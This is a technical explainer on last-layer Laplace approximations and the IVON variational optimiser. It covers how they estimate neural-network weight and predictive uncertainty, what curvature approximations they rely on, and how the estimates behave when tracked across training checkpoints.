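# Last-layer Laplace and IVON: estimating a neural network's uncertainty, and what the estimates show during training

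## Weight uncertainty and how it is measured

Last-layer Laplace and IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) are two methods for estimating how uncertain a neural network's predictions are. A neural network has many adjustable parameters, called weights, and ordinary training searches for one setting of them that fits a set of examples. Many other settings would fit the same examples about as well, and they can give different answers on new inputs. Both methods therefore replace the single setting with a probability distribution over weights. Last-layer Laplace adds a distribution over the final layer's weights after training. IVON is a training algorithm that learns a distribution over all the weights as it runs.

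People mostly use such estimates on trained networks, to decide which predictions to trust. A newer use is to track them during training and interpret changes as signs of what the network has learned. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, report that one form of uncertainty collapses around the time a network begins to solve problems it has not seen. Such a change could come from the network or from the way the method computes its estimate, and telling the two apart requires some knowledge of the method.

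### Prediction with a distribution over weights

Write w for all the weights of a network and D for its training data. A Bayesian treatment starts from a prior, p(w), which is a distribution over weights that does not depend on the data and is usually a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the training labels. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data:

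p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. It does not depend on w, so it only rescales the posterior, but it matters for choosing between models, as Arbel, Pitas and colleagues explain in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023).

Training a network with the common penalty on large weights approximately finds the most probable weight setting under a Bayesian model, called the MAP ("maximum a posteriori") estimate. The MAP estimate minimises the negative log posterior, which is, up to a constant, the training loss plus a term from the prior. With a Gaussian prior, that term is a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. The strength of the penalty corresponds to the prior precision, the inverse of the prior's variance.

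A MAP network makes one prediction per input. Bayesian prediction averages over all weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

In practice, we draw S weight settings from the posterior, run the input through each of the S networks, and average their output probabilities. Averaging changes little when the networks agree, but when they disagree, the average is less confident than the individual predictions.

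The marginal likelihood and the predictive average can't be computed exactly for a neural network of useful size. Both are integrals over a space with one dimension per weight, often millions or billions of them, and neither has a closed form. Sampling from the posterior avoids the need for a formula but takes a lot of computation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples by simulating a particle moving over a surface defined by the posterior. The distribution of these samples approaches the true posterior if the algorithm runs long enough. A single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and they used 512 of Google's TPU chips for an image classifier with only 20 layers.

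They offered these runs as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, not for practical use. To their knowledge, nobody had directly checked whether those methods match the true posterior on practical networks and datasets, and good scores on benchmark predictions do not show that they do. Last-layer Laplace and IVON both replace the posterior with one Gaussian, but the true posterior of a network has many separate peaks, so at best the Gaussian describes the area around one peak.

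### Curvature and its substitutes

A Gaussian needs a centre and a width. Training supplies the centre, and the width comes from the curvature of the loss. If a small change to a weight makes the loss climb steeply, the data leave little room for other values of that weight. If the loss hardly moves, they leave a lot. The second derivative of the loss measures this, and for a whole network the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian. For a single weight, the Gaussian approximation gives

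posterior variance = 1 / (curvature + prior precision)

and for many weights a matrix inverse takes the place of the division.

In a model that predicts w times x, with noise variance 1 and prior precision 1, the curvature is the sum of the squared inputs. If that sum is 99, the weight's variance falls from 1 under the prior to 0.01 under the posterior. A second weight whose input is always zero has no curvature, so its variance stays at 1 however many examples are added.

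Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, turn this into a count using effective dimensionality, a measure that David MacKay applied to neural networks in 1992. It is the sum of e / (e + z) over the eigenvalues e of the Hessian, where each e is the curvature along one direction in weight space and z is a constant that acts as the prior precision. The two weights above contribute 0.99 and 0. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) interprets the total as the number of directions that the data strongly determine. It also updates the prior precision by dividing this total by the squared length of the weight vector.

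Maddox and colleagues prove that in a linear model with k weights and n examples, where n is smaller than k, the weights keep exactly their prior variance along k − n directions. Most of the weight uncertainty in a model with far more weights than examples therefore comes straight from the prior. Moving the weights along these directions barely changes the model's output on the training data, and in their experiments with deep networks the same held on test inputs, so a wide distribution over weights does not necessarily make the predictions very uncertain.

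They compare only models with the same parameterisation, because the Hessian depends on how a network expresses its function. In many architectures, one can scale up one layer and scale down the next in a way that changes the curvature but none of the outputs. Within one training run the architecture stays fixed, but the scale of the weights drifts, so some of the change in curvature between two points of a run may not reflect any change in the network's function.

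A more immediate problem with the Hessian is that it can make the variance in the formula above negative, which is meaningless. This can happen away from a minimum, where a network's loss can curve downwards in some directions. Both methods therefore need a measure of curvature that is never negative.

The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix is one such substitute. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, define it as the Hessian of the loss after replacing the network with its linear approximation around the current weights. It is the sum over training examples of JᵀBJ, where J contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights and B is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. The usual losses are convex in the outputs, so B has no negative eigenvalues and neither does the sum.

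The Fisher matrix F measures how much the predictions change when the weights move a small step in a given direction. For a step Δ, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted distributions before and after, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is about ½ ΔᵀFΔ. The Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices are equal for squared error and for cross-entropy, the standard loss in classification. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) explains that this is because B does not depend on the label for these losses. The Fisher matrix's averaging over labels drawn from the network's own predictions therefore makes no difference.

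*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that the part of the Hessian this approximation leaves out is proportional to the network's errors on the training data. The omitted part shrinks as the fit improves and vanishes when the fit is perfect. The paper also warns against a related approximation that takes less compute, the "empirical Fisher", which multiplies together gradients computed from the actual training labels. Because it uses these labels instead of the network's predictions, it is not guaranteed to track curvature. The optimiser Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, which its inventors justified as an approximation of this kind.

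A toy network with one weight w, output w² and a single training target of 1 shows all of this. Its loss is ½(w² − 1)².

| Curvature measure | At w = 0.5 | At w = 1 (perfect fit) |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian | −0.5 | 4 |
| Gauss-Newton, equal to Fisher | 1 | 4 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0.56 | 0 |

Halfway through training, the Hessian is unusable and the Gauss-Newton value is a rough replacement. At the end, the Hessian and Gauss-Newton values agree, but the empirical Fisher has fallen to zero just where the data constrain the weight most tightly. The quality of a substitute for the Hessian therefore changes during training, and an uncertainty estimate based on it can change for that reason alone.

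In two-class classification, B equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one of the classes. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. As the network becomes more confident on its training examples, B shrinks and pushes the curvature towards zero. Unless J grows enough to compensate, the estimated variance of the weights rises back towards the prior variance. Weight variance can therefore increase late in training while the network is still improving.

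### From weights to predictions

Since weight variance is a poor guide to doubt about an answer, most studies measure uncertainty in the predictions. The usual tool is entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the possible answers. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when the answers share it equally; with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Given S sampled networks with predictions p₁ to p_S for the same input, the standard definitions are

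- total uncertainty: the entropy of the average prediction, H[(1/S) Σ pₛ]
- aleatoric uncertainty: the average of the individual entropies, (1/S) Σ H[pₛ]
- epistemic uncertainty: the total minus the aleatoric part

Suppose that, for a yes-or-no question, one sampled network gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.325 nats, which is the aleatoric part. The remaining 0.368 nats are epistemic and come from the networks' disagreement. If both networks instead gave 0.5, the average and the total would be the same, but all of the uncertainty would be aleatoric, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the averaged prediction alone.

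Aleatoric uncertainty is usually taken to reflect noise or ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty to come from not knowing the weights, so that it would shrink with more data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model. Critics have also found cases where the formula understates real disagreement. With S sampled networks, the epistemic term cannot exceed ln S, so the two networks above could not have scored more than 0.693 however much they disagreed.

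All of these quantities can be computed without knowing the right answer, which makes them attractive for monitoring. Checking how good they are generally does require labels, or at least inputs of known origin. Three tests are common. Calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a network is right on 70 of 100 answers that it gave with 80% confidence, that group has a gap of 0.10. The result depends somewhat on the grouping. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the log of the probability given to the right answer. Lower is better, and confident errors raise it sharply. A probability of 0.9 for the right answer contributes 0.105 nats, while a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.303. Out-of-distribution detection tests whether uncertainty is higher on inputs unlike the training data. It is commonly scored by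 AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

### Three meanings of "dynamics"

Studies differ in the variable over which they track changes in uncertainty. Qchohi and Rossi report three kinds of curve in one paper. They study transformers, the architecture behind language models, which must infer a hidden arithmetic rule from worked examples in the prompt and apply it to a new case.

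An uncertainty trajectory is the series of uncertainty estimates computed at successive checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during one training run. In one such trajectory, epistemic uncertainty peaks before the late jump in test accuracy that researchers call grokking.

The study compared finished networks that had each been trained on between 32 and 512 arithmetic tasks. Epistemic uncertainty was much lower in the networks trained on 256 tasks or more. This shows how the final network's uncertainty depends on its training data, but not how it changed during training. Two runs could reach the same final value, one by a steady decline and the other after a tall peak, and this comparison would not distinguish them. The study used last-layer Laplace only after training, fitting it to the final network of each run.

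They also held a trained network fixed and varied the number of worked examples in its prompt from 1 to 32. Accuracy rose with each addition, while epistemic uncertainty first rose and then fell. The weights and the distribution around them stayed the same throughout, so these changes are due to how the sampled networks respond to more examples in the prompt, not to training.

The trajectory is therefore the only one of these measurements that observes training. The exact posterior depends on the data, the prior and the architecture, which stay fixed in an ordinary run, so it doesn't change as training proceeds. Only the approximation changes. Its centre moves with the weights, and its width depends on the curvature the method finds there. Estimated epistemic uncertainty can fall between two checkpoints because the weights have reached a region where neighbouring networks agree on the answers,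 or because the method has fitted a narrower Gaussian. Last-layer Laplace and IVON use different rules to fit that Gaussian.

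## How the last-layer Laplace approximation works and what it costs

The Laplace approximation needs no change to training, so anyone with a finished network and its training data can add the Gaussian afterwards. Restricting it to the final layer keeps the computation small unless the network has very many possible outputs.

### From a trained network to a Gaussian

Let L(w) be the quantity that the MAP estimate minimises, with the training loss summed over all examples. Near the MAP estimate ŵ, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

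L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + gᵀ(w − ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀA(w − ŵ)

where g is the gradient of L at ŵ and A is its Hessian there. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the middle term disappears. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L(w)), and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, so

p(w | D) ≈ N(ŵ, A⁻¹), with A = H + δI

Here N(ŵ, A⁻¹) is the Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance A⁻¹, H is the Hessian of the loss without the penalty, δ is the prior precision and I is the identity matrix. For a single weight, the covariance reduces to the earlier variance formula.

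The last-layer version splits the network in two. Everything before the final layer turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), called its features. The final layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix W to give one score, or logit, per possible answer, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The method keeps every weight inside φ at its trained value and applies the expansion only to W, so the problem reduces to logistic regression on fixed features.

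This removes one of the difficulties with the Hessian. The loss of a logistic regression is convex in its weights, so H has no negative eigenvalues at any value of W, and the Gauss-Newton matrix is no longer a substitute. As Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, point out, the two matrices coincide for the last layer. Written out, the curvature is a sum over training examples:

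H = Σ B ⊗ φφᵀ

B is again the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs, which for a softmax is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. Each example adds curvature in the direction of its own feature vector.

In regression, B is one over the noise variance. *CLAPS* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses the regression version to set the widths of prediction intervals. It uses a separate noise variance for each input, so noisy examples contribute less curvature. Given the noise levels, the width of the Gaussian depends only on the features and the prior.

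The Laplace approximation dates from the 18th century, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992. His procedure alternated between training the network and re-estimating the prior precision until both converged. It was hard to use on larger networks because the size of the Hessian grows with the square of the number of weights. In 2018, Ritter, Botev and Barber replaced the Hessian with a Kronecker-factored approximation that works on networks already in use (*A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks*). Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig then gave a theoretical argument for applying the Laplace approximation to only the last layer (*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, 2020).

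*Laplace Redux* collected the variants in a library for the deep learning framework PyTorch. By default, the library fits a Kronecker-factored Gaussian to the last layer of a trained network. *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent library for the JAX framework. The JAX library uses products of the curvature matrix and a vector, so it doesn't need to store the matrix, but it did not yet include a general Kronecker factorisation when the paper was written.

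### Storing the curvature

The transformer that Qchohi and Rossi trained has 512 features before its final layer. It does arithmetic modulo 29, so there are 29 possible answers and W has 512 × 29 = 14,848 weights. A language model of the same width with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have 25.6 million weights in its final layer. The table shows how many numbers have to be stored for each form of the curvature.

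| Form of the curvature | 29 outputs | 50,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 220 million | 655 trillion |
| Kronecker factors | 263,000 | 2.5 billion |
| Diagonal | 14,848 | 25.6 million |

The full matrix records how every weight varies with every other. With 29 outputs, it takes up about 0.9 gigabytes in single precision, which a modern GPU can hold, but the number of steps needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights.

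The diagonal version keeps only each weight's own curvature, which can seriously distort the uncertainty estimates. If two features always have equal values in the training data, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. For example, suppose every entry of the 2 × 2 curvature matrix is 9 and the prior precision is 1. For an unfamiliar input with only one feature active, the full matrix gives a logit variance of 0.53, while the diagonal gives 0.10. For a familiar input with both features active, the full matrix gives 0.11 and the diagonal gives 0.20. The diagonal version is therefore overconfident about the unfamiliar input and underconfident about the familiar one.

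Kronecker factoring approximates H by replacing its sum of products with a product of two sums. A 512 × 512 factor collects the feature products φφᵀ, and a 29 × 29 factor averages the output curvature B. The two factors contain 262,144 and 841 numbers. *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) gives the computation needed to invert them as the sum of the cubes of their side lengths, whereas inverting the full matrix requires the product of those cubes. For this layer, factoring reduces the computation by a factor of about 24,000.

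The replacement is exact if B is the same for every example, but inaccurate when confidence and features are related. For example, a yes-or-no classifier might have 50 examples that activate only feature 1, each with a predicted probability of 0.5, and 50 that activate only feature 2, each with a predicted probability of 0.99. With a prior precision of 1, the exact variances of the two weights are 0.07 and 0.67. Kronecker factoring averages the output curvature over both groups and gives both weights a variance of 0.13. If a network becomes confident about some kinds of example earlier than others, this error changes during training.

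A common shortcut for including the prior causes a smaller problem. It adds √δ to the diagonal of each factor, so the product of the factors contains the intended δI but also two cross terms that make the Gaussian too narrow. Daxberger and colleagues describe an alternative that uses the factors' eigenvalues to include the prior exactly.

They also compared the three forms on a small image classifier, using all of its weights. The Kronecker and full versions had almost the same test log-likelihood (−0.282 and −0.285), and the diagonal version was somewhat worse (−0.302). Epistemic uncertainty matters most on unfamiliar inputs, and the full version was the best at detecting unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 0.876. The Kronecker version (0.836) was barely better than the diagonal (0.832). Predictions with the full version took about twice as long.

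With a large vocabulary, even the Kronecker version takes a lot of memory and computation. The feature factor stays at 512 × 512, but the output factor grows with the square of the vocabulary. At 50,000 tokens it has 2.5 billion entries, or 10 gigabytes, and inverting it takes on the order of 10¹⁴ steps. The transformers in *Laplace Redux* didn't have this problem because they were text classifiers with two or five possible answers. A model that predicts the next word needs a simpler approximation of the output factor, such as a diagonal or one that keeps only the largest eigenvalues.

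For ordinary classifiers, the running time is small. In the ReLU paper, Kristiadi and colleagues took 23 seconds to fit a last-layer Gaussian to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 78 seconds to fit a Kronecker-factored Gaussian over all layers. Predicting on the whole test set took 1.2 seconds without a Gaussian, 1.7 seconds with the last-layer version and 151 seconds with the all-layer version. The all-layer version is slower mostly because it has to run the whole network again for each sample of the weights, while the last-layer version computes the features once and reuses them for every sample.

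### From the Gaussian to a prediction

The general way to predict is to sample weights and average the resulting predictions. To draw one sample with Kronecker factors, we fill a matrix the size of W with independent standard normal numbers, multiply it on the left by the inverse square root of one factor and on the right by the inverse square root of the other, and add the result to the trained W. The error of the averaged prediction shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. According to Daxberger and colleagues, 10 or 20 samples are standard.

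For a yes-or-no question there is also a closed formula. The logit is a weighted sum of Gaussian weights, so it is itself Gaussian, with a mean m equal to the trained network's logit and a variance v = φᵀA⁻¹φ. The predicted probability is the average of the logistic function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) over this Gaussian. That average has no exact formula, but the logistic function is close to the probit function, the cumulative distribution of a standard normal, after a rescaling by √(π/8). Swapping one for the other makes the integral solvable, and swapping back gives the probit formula:

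p(yes | x, D) ≈ σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

Uncertainty about the weights divides the logit by a number greater than one, which moves the probability towards a half. The logit keeps its sign, so the yes-or-no decision stays the same.

With more than two classes, a common extension divides each logit by its own factor of this kind before the softmax. Adding the same amount to all 29 logits doesn't change the probabilities, so the data don't constrain such shifts and the prior alone determines their variance. This variance doesn't affect sampled predictions, but the formula counts it as uncertainty because it ignores correlations between logits. The formula also gives only the averaged prediction, so separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty requires samples or a further approximation.

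A very small final layer makes the formula concrete. It has one feature, a yes-or-no answer and a prior precision of 1. All 100 training examples have a feature value of 1, and the trained layer gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for them. (For this to be the MAP estimate, about 92 of the labels must be "yes"; the prior pulls the fit down slightly.) The weight is ln 9, or 2.20. Each example contributes a curvature of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so

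weight variance = 1 / (100 × 0.09 + 1) = 0.1

At feature value x, the logit has mean 2.20x and variance 0.1x². At the familiar value of 1, the variance is 0.1, and the probit formula lowers the probability only from 0.900 to 0.896. At a value of 5, the variance is 2.5, and the formula raises the probability of "no" from the trained layer's estimate of about 1 in 59,000 to about 1 in 2,450.

### Confidence far from the data

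Kristiadi and colleagues studied how ReLU networks behave on inputs increasingly far from the training data. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. Multiplying the input to such a network by a growing number eventually makes the logits grow in proportion, so an ordinary trained network becomes almost completely certain about inputs unlike any in its training data.

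A Gaussian over the last layer puts a ceiling on this. Far from the data, the features grow in proportion to the input, and so do both the mean of the logit and its standard deviation. The 1 in the probit formula becomes negligible and the ratio settles at a constant. For a two-class network, the limiting confidence is at most

σ( ‖ŵ‖ / √((π/8) s) )

where ‖ŵ‖ is the length of the last-layer weight vector and s is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance A⁻¹, that is, the variance in the direction that the data determine best.

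The ceiling can be very high. In the one-feature example, the ratio is 2.20/√(0.1π/8), or 11.1, so the probability of "no" never falls below about 1 in 65,000, which is too small to express meaningful doubt. More data weaken the guarantee by shrinking s. With 1,000 examples instead of 100 and the same fitted weight, the ratio is 33, and the ceiling is indistinguishable from certainty.

Last-layer Laplace gives much lower confidence when an unfamiliar input activates features that the training data did not use. Suppose the example has a second feature, equal to zero in all 100 training examples. Its weight has a MAP estimate of zero and keeps its prior variance of 1. For a new input with feature values 1 and 5, the mean of the logit is still 2.20, but its variance is 0.1 + 25 = 25.1, and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.90 to 0.66. If the earlier layers turn an unfamiliar input into familiar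 features, a Gaussian over the last layer gives it the same uncertainty as a familiar input. This is one reason the last layer may not be enough.

The ReLU paper's experiments are consistent with this. On two-class problems, the trained networks had an average confidence of at least 98.8% on images of random noise scaled up by 100, and last-layer Laplace lowered it to between 51% and 68%. With ten classes, which the theorem does not cover, and noise scaled up by 2,000, last-layer Laplace lowered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, confidence stayed at 99.9% with last-layer Laplace, while a Kronecker-factored Gaussian over all layers lowered it to 55.6%. The last-layer version's AUROC for telling noise from digits was about 0.10, far worse than guessing.

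Tuning contributed even to the good results. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance partly by rewarding high uncertainty on random noise images, then tested on scaled-up noise. This shows that a last-layer Gaussian can be uncertain far from the data when tuned for that purpose, but not that other ways of choosing the prior would give the same result.

### Choosing the prior precision

The simplest choice for δ is the value implied by the training loss. If that loss is an average over 50,000 examples plus 0.0005/2 times the sum of the squared weights, then δ = 50,000 × 0.0005 = 25. The factor of 50,000 is needed because L sums the loss over examples, while training averages it. In practice, people usually treat training and fitting the Gaussian as separate steps and tune δ after training, especially for a downloaded network whose training settings they don't know.

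One way of tuning is to try several values and keep the one that gives the best log-likelihood on held-out validation data. Since such data resemble the training set, this says little about strange inputs, and Kristiadi and colleagues added noise images because they found it inadequate for controlling confidence there. Another way needs no held-out data. It maximises the Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood, which as a function of δ is

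−½ [ δ‖ŵ‖² + log det(H/δ + I) ] + constant

The first term favours a small δ if the weights are large. The second penalises a prior much wider than the posterior. In the two-feature example the maximum is at about δ = 0.2.

The table shows the effect of δ on that example, with the trained weights held fixed.

| Prior precision | Variance of weight 1 (100 examples) | Variance of weight 2 (no data) | P(yes) at features (1, 0) | P(yes) at features (1, 5) |
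|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.110 | 10 | 0.896 | 0.555 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.896 | 0.661 |
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.1 | 0.898 | 0.825 |

Changing δ changes every variance, but by different factors. A hundredfold change in δ changes the variance of the well-determined weight by a factor of two and that of the undetermined weight by a factor of a hundred. The choice of δ therefore hardly affects the estimated uncertainty on familiar inputs but determines it on unfamiliar ones. An epistemic uncertainty of 0.3 nats, for example, means little by itself, and the uncertainties of two networks are comparable only if their priors were set in a comparable way.

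Two papers appear to disagree about how much the prior matters. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz and colleagues, 2022) describes the uncertainty estimates as very sensitive to the prior. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (Grasselli, Chong and colleagues, 2025) reports that varying the corresponding term over several orders of magnitude barely affects the last-layer variance. It studies regression, mostly for predicting the properties of atoms and molecules. The arithmetic above helps explain the difference, because it also shows that the prior has almost no effect where the training data cover the feature directions in use.

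Grasselli and colleagues find it crucial to calibrate an overall constant that multiplies the whole covariance, which in regression acts as a noise level. A small test by Weber and colleagues supports this. They fitted a sine wave with a small network and computed the last-layer Gaussian from the full curvature matrix. When they tuned only the prior precision, the test NLL was 1.53 with the marginal likelihood as the target and 1.28 with the NLL itself as the target. When they also tuned the noise level, the values fell to 0.48 and 0.45. The network was the same in all four cases, so calibration alone caused the threefold difference in the score. Standard classification has no separate noise level to tune, so the prior precision is the main control.

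### Fitting partway through training

One can track uncertainty during training by repeating the fit at each checkpoint, which the software allows. Weber and colleagues note that, with a Gaussian prior, the Gauss-Newton curvature gives a valid covariance at any weights. The calculation therefore returns a number at step 500 as well as at the end of training, but its derivation assumes that L is at a minimum.

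Suppose we stop training in the one-feature example when the weight reaches 1. The predicted probability is then 0.73, each example contributes a curvature of 0.197, and the weight variance is 1/20.7, or 0.048. The standard deviation is 0.22, so the most probable weight, 2.20, is more than five standard deviations from the Gaussian's centre at 1. Keeping the gradient term in the expansion would move the centre to 1.88, but the standard method drops that term.

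The variance is also misleading. It rises from 0.048 at this checkpoint to 0.1 at the end of training, although the features, and hence the exact posterior over this weight, are the same at both points.

A direct remedy for the last layer is to hold the features fixed at each checkpoint, train the last layer to its minimum, and fit the Gaussian there. This is possible because the loss is convex when the features are fixed. The resulting trajectory describes each checkpoint's features with the best last layer for them, which is not quite the network that was being trained. It could look more certain than the real network if the features become useful before the real last layer has learned to use them.

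Antorán and colleagues proposed a related correction for the case where the Gaussian covers all the weights and a linear approximation replaces the network. They find the minimum of the linear model and use it only to choose the prior precision, so the mean predictions are still the network's own. On a 50-layer image classifier with 23 million weights, this cut the test NLL from 0.57 to 0.19 with a single prior precision. Without the correction, the method can badly overstate uncertainty. On a toy regression problem, its error bars were wider than the spread of the data.

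They compared the predictions from the corrected and uncorrected priors at several stages of training, and the difference grew with more optimisation instead of shrinking as training converged. The error from ignoring the gradient can therefore change during training. In networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between layers, L has no minimum over all the weights, because shrinking the weights before such a layer lowers the penalty without changing the output. A last-layer Gaussian avoids this problem, since L does have a minimum over the final layer's weights once the earlier weights are fixed.

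Changing the prior also moves the minimum. In the example, the marginal likelihood was highest at a prior precision of about 0.2, where the most probable weight is 2.40 instead of 2.20. MacKay's procedure would retrain the network at this point, but that takes too much compute for a modern network, so the usual practice is to update the prior once and keep the old weights. Some methods instead use the marginal likelihood to update the prior repeatedly during training. Daxberger and colleagues found that this worked reliably only with a Gaussian over all the weights, and they left the last-layer version out of their comparison because it performed so poorly.

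Each new fit also needs another pass over the training data, because the features and probabilities in H depend on the current weights. At 23 seconds per fit, as on CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints would take about 38 minutes, which is manageable. For a large model, a full pass at every checkpoint would take considerable compute, and tuning the prior each time would add to it.

Keeping δ constant across checkpoints avoids the tuning but does not make the checkpoints fully comparable, because the features keep changing. Suppose that between two checkpoints all the features in the two-feature example double and the final weights halve. The network still gives the same answers, but for the unfamiliar input the variance of the logit rises from 25 to 100, and the averaged probability of "yes" falls from 0.66 to 0.59. Retuning δ at each checkpoint can compensate for such a change of scale, but the trajectory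 then also reflects changes in the prior.

How much this matters depends on how far the features move. Grasselli and colleagues expect them to stay fairly constant, since studies report that the final layer's weights change the most during training. They draw on neural tangent kernel theory, which describes very wide networks whose features hardly change. That assumption fits delayed generalisation poorly. Qchohi and Rossi cite work on modular addition in which the network generalises only after leaving the regime where this theory applies. If the same holds for their task, the features change most around the jump in test accuracy, and last-layer fits before and after the jump would describe Gaussians over weights on different features.

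## How IVON learns a variance for every weight

Unlike last-layer Laplace, IVON updates its Gaussian at every training step, so each checkpoint includes a distribution without another pass through the training data. The variances depend on a running average over past steps, which changes very slowly with the usual settings.

### The variational objective

IVON belongs to variational inference, which turns the search for the posterior into an optimisation problem. We choose a family of simple distributions and look for the member, q, that best approximates the posterior. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, introduced IVON as a way to minimise

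L(q) = λ E_q[ℓ(θ)] + KL(q ‖ p)

Here θ is a setting of the weights drawn from q, ℓ(θ) is the average training loss per example, p is the prior, E_q denotes the average over q, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The expected loss is low if q concentrates on weights that fit the data, and the divergence is low if q stays close to the prior. The effective sample size λ sets the balance between them. If λ equals N, the number of training examples, then λℓ is the total training loss and the objective is the standard one for variational inference.

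With no restriction on q, the minimum would be the exact posterior, a result that Khan (2025), in *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes*, credits to Arnold Zellner. IVON considers only Gaussians in which each weight has its own mean m and standard deviation σ, with no correlations between weights. The divergence then contains a term −log σ for each weight, which grows as the Gaussian narrows, while the expected loss usually grows as it widens. The two effects balance when

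σ² = 1 / (λ(c + δ))

where c is the curvature of ℓ in that weight, averaged over q. In IVON, δ is the weight decay, which equals the prior precision divided by λ. (The previous section used δ for the prior precision itself.)

This is almost the Laplace formula, since λc is the curvature of the total loss and λδ is the prior precision. But Laplace uses the curvature at the centre of the Gaussian, while the variational formula averages it over the whole Gaussian. In the toy network with output w² and target 1, the Hessian at w = 0.5 is −0.5. Averaged over a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, the curvature is 1, because many sampled weights lie where the loss curves upwards. With a standard deviation below about 0.29, the average is still negative, so averaging does not guarantee a valid variance.

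### From gradient descent to Newton steps

Alex Graves in 2011 and Charles Blundell and colleagues in 2015 minimised this objective by treating m and σ as ordinary parameters and taking gradient steps in both. Khan, Nielsen and colleagues point out in *Fast and Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning by Weight-Perturbation in Adam* (2018) that this doubles the number of parameters to optimise, and that an optimiser such as Adam must store running averages for both. The gradients are also noisier, since each comes from a random draw of the weights. Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues write in *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) that these methods usually converged very slowly on large problems, and that there seemed to be no reported results with them on ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers have also blamed poor priors and a poor balance between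 data and prior, so slow optimisation may not be the whole explanation.

Equal steps in the mean m can change the distribution q by very different amounts. Moving the mean by 0.01 completely changes a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.001 (the divergence between old and new is 50 nats), but barely changes one with a standard deviation of 1 (0.00005 nats). Natural-gradient descent corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of q's Fisher matrix. For the mean of a Gaussian with independent weights, this multiplies each weight's gradient by the weight's variance, so the step is smaller for weights that the data determine more precisely.

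Khan and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called Variational Online Newton, or VON. At each step it draws θ from the current Gaussian and updates a curvature estimate h and the mean m of each weight:

h ← (1 − ρ)h + ρ × (second derivative of ℓ at θ)

m ← m − ρ × (gradient of ℓ at θ + δm) / (h + δ)

The step size is ρ, and the variance is 1/(N(h + δ)). The second line resembles Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature. If the loss is a parabola, the result is exactly the distance to the minimum.

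VON is hard to use on a neural network because it needs a second derivative for every weight, which ordinary backpropagation does not provide. It also fails if the loss curves downwards for long enough, because h + δ becomes negative and the variance is meaningless. Khan and colleagues avoided both problems by replacing the second derivative with the average of the squared gradients of the individual training examples, which is never negative. The result is Variational Online Gauss-Newton, or VOGN.

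Despite its name, VOGN squares gradients computed from the actual labels, so its estimate is the diagonal of the empirical Fisher matrix. That matrix can fall to zero at a perfect fit, as the first section showed. Drawing the weights at random reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When the toy network's weight w has a mean of 1, the perfect fit, and a standard deviation of 0.1, the average squared gradient is about 0.18, while the average curvature is 4.06.

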